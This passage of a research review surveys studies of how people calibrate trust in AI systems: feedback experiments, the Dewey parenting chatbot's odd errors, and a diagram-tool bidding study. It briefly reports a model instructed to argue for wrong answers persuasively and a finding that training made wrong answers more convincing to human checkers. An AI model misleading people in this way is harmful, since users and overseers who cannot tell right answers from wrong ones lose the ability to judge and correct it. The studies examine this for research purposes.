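This average combines two kinds of reaction. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback. Among the estimates that did change, the changes were about 95% of the size Bayes' rule required. The 95% figure leaves out everyone who barely reacted, so it doesn't show that people are nearly ideal learners. Estimates were also more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected, which fits the larger effect of wrong answers in the 2024 survey.

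A person may learn something from an answer but report the same estimate, either because they rounded to the nearest ten or because their belief changed too little for them to move the slider. Some of the unchanged beliefs in Vafa and colleagues' survey may have been small changes that people didn't report.

### What people learn when they see the right answers

People can learn quite a lot about when to trust an AI if they get immediate feedback. Li and Steyvers (*Learning to Trust*, 2026) showed 200 people an AI's answer to a visual question along with its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the answer was right and found out at once. The AI was right half the time in every group, but the meaning of its stated confidence differed between groups.

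| How the AI's confidence related to its accuracy | Participants' accuracy, first 10 rounds | Last 10 of 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Higher when it was right, without a general bias | 62% | 86% |
| Too high overall | 55% | 87% |
| Too low overall | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that it was higher when the AI was wrong | 42% | 69% |

People easily corrected for an AI that was always overconfident or always underconfident, but they found the reversed pattern much harder. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of participants in the reversed group still judged no more than 60% of the answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

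A model whose errors don't follow what people find difficult presents a similar problem, since users may have to give up an expectation instead of adjusting it. But the experiment was much easier to learn from than real use. It had one kind of task and one number to watch, and someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time.

### What people learn without them

Chatbot users seldom learn right away whether an answer was correct. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Only some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation.

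With feedback, people adopted the consistently right assistant's answer 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one's 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two assistants were equally persuasive. This was a hard test because the questions misled most people, who got only 47% right on their own when choosing between two answers, and because the model's replies were meant to persuade them. Five conversations also gave people little time to get to know an assistant.

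The researchers give reasons why ordinary users may be in the same position as the group without feedback. People often ask about things they don't know. The results of financial or career advice arrive late and have many causes, and a question about history or a friendship may never get a definite answer.

People could also misjudge a model's reliability because they notice some errors more often than others. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, both on questions that a user can easily check and on questions that they can't. The user notices 90% of the errors on the easily checked questions and 20% of the errors on the others. They therefore see wrong answers to 9% of the easily checked questions and 2% of the others, and may conclude that the model is more reliable on the questions they can't easily check.

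### Months of use

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes how users learn through long experience where a model is reliable. They learn more slowly when their tasks are more varied. In one version of the theory, where reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks, a user whose tasks differ along one dimension needs about four times as many checked answers to halve their worst uncertainty, while a user whose tasks differ along three dimensions needs about sixteen times as many. Someone who uses a chatbot for one kind of report can therefore learn its weak points much faster than someone who uses it for everything.

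The map also goes out of date when developers release a new model. A user who stopped giving the old model spreadsheets after a bad experience won't discover that its successor can do them. Gans, who developed the theory, calls this an abstention trap. Occasionally retrying an abandoned task would be enough to escape it.

Evidence from actual users is limited. Anthropic (2026) compared conversations with its Claude models in February 2026 and found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points when comparing people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points after also allowing for the model, the country and the type of use.

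Experienced users may have learned which tasks to hand over, but they succeeded more often even within the same task, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. They may also write better prompts. They more often worked through a job with the model instead of handing it over in one instruction. Claude judged which conversations were successful, so the figures leave out any errors it failed to recognise.

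Anthropic also notes that early users may have been more skilled from the start, and that people who found the model unhelpful may have stopped using it before the six months ended. A study could show how much users learn by following the same people from their first week and regularly asking them to predict the model's errors.

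## How people react when an AI fails at something easy

People can learn where an AI is reliable only if they keep using it, and an absurd mistake may put them off. The results of two experiments on this seem to conflict. Parents who saw a chatbot make strange mistakes lost far more confidence in it than parents who saw it make understandable ones. But people who watched a diagram tool fail on simple diagrams were willing to pay almost as much to use it as people who watched it fail on complex ones.

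### A chatbot that answered the wrong question

Dreyfuss and Raux ran the parenting experiment in the summer of 2024 with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, a website created by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey scores how similar a parent's question is to each question on a prepared list, and shows the answer to the best match if its score is high enough. The website's staff have checked the prepared answers, so when Dewey makes a mistake, it typically gives a sound answer to a question the parent didn't ask.

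The researchers wanted pairs of errors that were equally useless but differed in how strange they were. They labelled about 2,200 real conversations and found around 40 pairs in which two parents had asked the same thing and Dewey had misunderstood both. For each conversation, about 35 other parents estimated the chance that a reasonable human would have misunderstood the question in the same way, and about 26 rated the answer's usefulness from 1 to 5. The researchers kept five pairs.

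| What the parent asked | Less reasonable answer | More reasonable answer | Median chance a human would misunderstand this way | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which car seat is best? | Baby food brands | Where in the car to install the seat | 0.5% and 13% | 1.24 and 1.41 |
| Can I eat chicken salad while pregnant? | Chicken liver | Salad | 3% and 23% | 2.12 and 2.69 |
| Is Covid in pregnancy a risk to the baby? | Birth at 37 weeks | Covid and fertility | 6% and 19% | 1.65 and 1.79 |
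| My baby has Covid. Will it be OK? | Vaccine approval for infants | Covid during pregnancy | 10% and 20% | 1.76 and 2.00 |
| How soon after a birth can I get pregnant? | Sex and ovulation | When to resume sex after a birth | 12% and 24.5% | 2.15 and 2.53 |

The better answers were reasonable only by comparison, since the typical rater gave even these less than a one-in-four chance of coming from a sensible person.

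In the main experiment, 905 people who had children, were expecting one or were trying to conceive each read five conversations. The first three were good and the same for everyone. The last two contained errors; 451 people saw the reasonable errors from the pairs, and 454 saw the unreasonable ones. After each conversation, participants estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly, with a bonus for accuracy, and rated their trust in it.

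Both groups lost confidence after the errors, but among people who saw unreasonable errors, estimates fell 80% further and trust fell 75% further. The groups' estimates differed by about 14 percentage points after the first error, and the published regressions imply a difference of about 17 points after the second. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, Dewey, and raters had found a large majority of its answers highly useful, so the people who saw unreasonable errors probably made less accurate estimates.

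Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to more than 500 parenting articles, both free. Of those who had seen reasonable errors, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey a question.

The difference in later use is about 15 people against 6, so it is much weaker evidence than the choice of link. The researchers also identified returning users by their internet address, which would miss a parent who took the survey at home and opened Dewey on a phone elsewhere.

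The paired answers may not have been equally useless either. Raters gave the more reasonable answer a higher average score in all five pairs, by 0.3 points on average. None of these differences was statistically significant, but 26 ratings per answer are too few to detect a small one. The researchers adjusted for usefulness in their analysis, which should remove much of the problem.

### Bidding to use a diagram tool

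Anthis and colleagues showed 577 American adults a tool that draws slideshow diagrams. Participants first watched it attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to an arrangement of seven boxes with a fork. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants predicted each result before seeing it, and at the end they saw a summary that included the percentage of errors.

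Participants then saw sketches of eight more diagrams. For each one they wrote a prompt and bid for the chance to have the tool draw it, knowing that a correct diagram would earn them 50 cents. A computer drew a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price, not the bid, and used the tool. If the bid was lower, they paid nothing and couldn't use the tool.

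This method, which economists call Becker–DeGroot–Marschak, rewards people for bidding what they think the chance is worth. Suppose someone believes the tool has a 60% chance of success, which makes an attempt worth 30 cents. If they bid 40 cents and the price is 35, they pay 35 cents for something worth 30. If they bid 20 cents and the price is 25, they miss the chance to buy it for less than it is worth. Bidding 30 cents avoids both mistakes. Dividing a bid by 50 cents therefore gives a rough measure of the person's confidence.

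| Errors seen in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Average bid | Chance of success the bid implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

Participants bid less when they saw more errors, as the researchers had expected. But between the top and bottom rows, the success rate they saw fell by 40 points, while the confidence implied by their bids fell by only 12. Bids also reflect things other than the tool's record. Participants had to write the prompts themselves, didn't find out whether the prompts had worked until the end of the study, and may have disliked the risk of losing money.

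People bid about the same amount whether they had seen errors on simple diagrams (23 cents on average) or complex ones (25 cents; p = 0.161). The type of diagram did not matter more when they had seen several errors instead of one.

The position of the errors could still have an effect despite this result. The researchers planned the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents. Given the uncertainty they report, the true difference could be as large as about 3 cents, the same as the gap between people who saw one error and people who saw three.

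One group, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, did react to easy errors. After seeing five errors, they bid clearly less if the errors were on simple diagrams. Those who saw errors on simple diagrams also bid 9 cents less than people in the same condition who follow AI news daily or weekly. The researchers did not predict this result, which came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a new test. It would fit the parenting result, though, because fewer than two in five of the parents said they had ever interacted with an AI.

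### Why the results may differ

In the experiment with parents, both parents in a pair had asked the same question, and the errors differed in how strange they were. The diagram experiment instead varied the difficulty of the task on which the tool failed. Advice about baby food in reply to a question about car seats is bizarre, but a wrong drawing of three boxes may only be disappointing.

The diagrams were also all fairly easy for a person. In the groups that saw five errors, the hardest "easy" failure was a chain of five boxes, and the easiest "hard" one was five boxes with a fork. A larger difference in difficulty might have produced a larger effect.

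Parents may also have overlooked some of the reasonable errors. The instructions said that the answers varied in quality, but not which ones were wrong. A parent who read that salad is "absolutely" a healthy choice in pregnancy could easily have counted it as a good answer about chicken salad. The summary of errors in the diagram experiment prevented this.

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, found a similar pattern with 225 people and a set of invented classifiers, programs that sorted sentences by whether the writer wanted a laptop or a jacket. Three of the classifiers were right 73% of the time. People judged the one that failed on easy sentences, such as one asking for pockets and a hood, to be the least accurate, and the one that failed on sentences nobody could classify, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one", to be the most accurate. The researchers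 had expected people to notice fewer errors on harder sentences. A similar difference in noticing errors could also explain part of the gap between the two groups of parents.

Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that odd errors change what people believe about a tool without changing what they will pay for it. In their data, expectations about AI fell more after errors on simple diagrams (p = 0.036). This evidence is thin because the questions were about AI in general, such as whether it makes the participant more productive, and the test was one-sided. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.07.

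The parents changed their choices as well as their beliefs. But their choice cost nothing and the alternative was also good, so a modest loss of confidence could have changed it. To bid, people have to estimate how often the tool will work, and the diagram participants had just seen that rate.

### Matching expectations and being clear

The diagram tool's errors were also easy to learn, since they all fell at one end of the scale. Anthis and colleagues propose that people's reactions to a jagged frontier depend on alignment and clarity. Alignment is how well the tool's successes and failures match what the user expected, and clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can and can't do. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because a user whose expectations are right needs few examples to confirm them. But a user can also become certain about a surprising tool, through long experience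 or because its pattern of errors is obvious.

Neither requires the tool to resemble a person. Their example is the calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it does. The table compares it with three other tools.

| | The user is sure where it fails | The user is unsure where it fails |
|---|---|---|
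| **It fails where the user expects** | A calculator, which can't write a letter | A chatbot that fails on some hard questions, with no sign of which ones |
| **It fails where the user does not expect** | A diagram tool that always fails on the simplest diagrams | Dewey, which answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food |

Someone who sees a diagram tool fail on every short chain of boxes can draw those by hand and use the tool for the rest. But a parent who gets baby food advice from Dewey can't predict which question it will misunderstand next, so they can only adjust by trusting all its answers less.

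An older experiment, in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), supports the idea that clarity matters. People on an imaginary assembly line decided whether to accept an AI's verdict on each object or ignore it and have the answer computed. Accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and computing the answer earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only if the AI was more than 80% likely to be right.

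The AI's errors followed a hidden rule, such as failing on every small circle. One worker first learned to reject the AI's answers on small red circles, then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes before about the 45th round, and after that she distrusted the AI on all small circles. Workers earned more when the rule was simple than when it had two parts, such as failing on objects that were either red and square or small and round. They earned less when the objects had more features.

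Exceptions to the rule made learning much harder. In one version, the AI was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others. The share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half, whereas it rose over time when the AI was wrong only on objects that fitted the rule. The payments may partly explain this. In the version with exceptions, accepting the AI's answer on an object outside the rule earned only 1 cent on average, so workers had little reason to trust it even on those objects.

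Bansal and colleagues used 25 workers per version and dropped the worst-performing quarter, so ordinary users would probably learn more slowly. The objects were abstract shapes, so nobody had prior expectations about them. The results therefore show that people benefit from a clear pattern in the AI's errors, but not how they react when such a pattern contradicts their expectations.

Anthis and colleagues propose testing this by hiding the pattern in a diagram tool's errors, for example by making it fail at random or when a label contains unusual characters. They expect people to use the tool less when they can't see the pattern than they did when it failed on simple diagrams.

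### Giving up a useful tool

The parenting experiment is the more direct evidence that people abandon useful tools after odd errors. The share of parents who chose Dewey was about ten percentage points lower among those who had seen it make unreasonable errors. Many of the parents who turned away from Dewey may have lost little, because the articles were also good. Someone with no other source of help would lose more.

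People who already depend on an AI seem less likely to stop using it after it makes a mistake. In the interviews reported in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), errors did not noticeably change how much people used AI if they felt it had made them more capable, even when the errors had consequences. An American medical student said of a chatbot he had asked for investment advice, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." People who had given up on AI after an early failure would be unlikely to report such gains, so these interviews don't show that early failures are harmless.

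Avoiding a tool because its errors are strange can also be a poor way to avoid harm. A user who asks for a car seat and is offered baby food will notice the mistake. Telling a user who asks about chicken salad in pregnancy that salad is fine is more dangerous, because the reply looks like an answer to the question. A user who leaves a chatbot with bizarre errors for one with plausible errors could end up accepting more wrong answers.

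Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people who rate answers during a model's training could also consider how reasonable its mistakes look. Users might then judge the model more accurately. But more human-looking mistakes could also lead people to accept more wrong answers, as the checkers in Wen and colleagues' experiment did once training had made wrong answers more convincing.

### Trusting it with easy work after a hard success

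Neither experiment directly measured the opposite mistake of trusting an AI too much because of its successes. All the parents saw Dewey give the same three good answers, so that experiment couldn't isolate the effect of what it got right. The diagram participants who saw errors on simple diagrams also saw the tool succeed on complex ones, but the main comparison used their average bids, which can't show whether they then trusted it with simple diagrams.

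Suppose two people who have seen the tool fail on simple diagrams each bid on two simple diagrams, four middling ones and two complex ones. One has learned the pattern and bids 10 cents on each simple diagram, 25 on each middling one and 40 on each complex one. The other ignores the pattern and bids 25 cents on everything. Both people's bids average 25 cents, but the second person will often pay for simple diagrams that the tool is likely to get wrong.

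Anthis and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could compare the bids on simple and complex diagrams. The closest evidence so far is Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment. About a third of the participants with a human-like AI delegated every task to it, including the easy ones that people did better than the AI.
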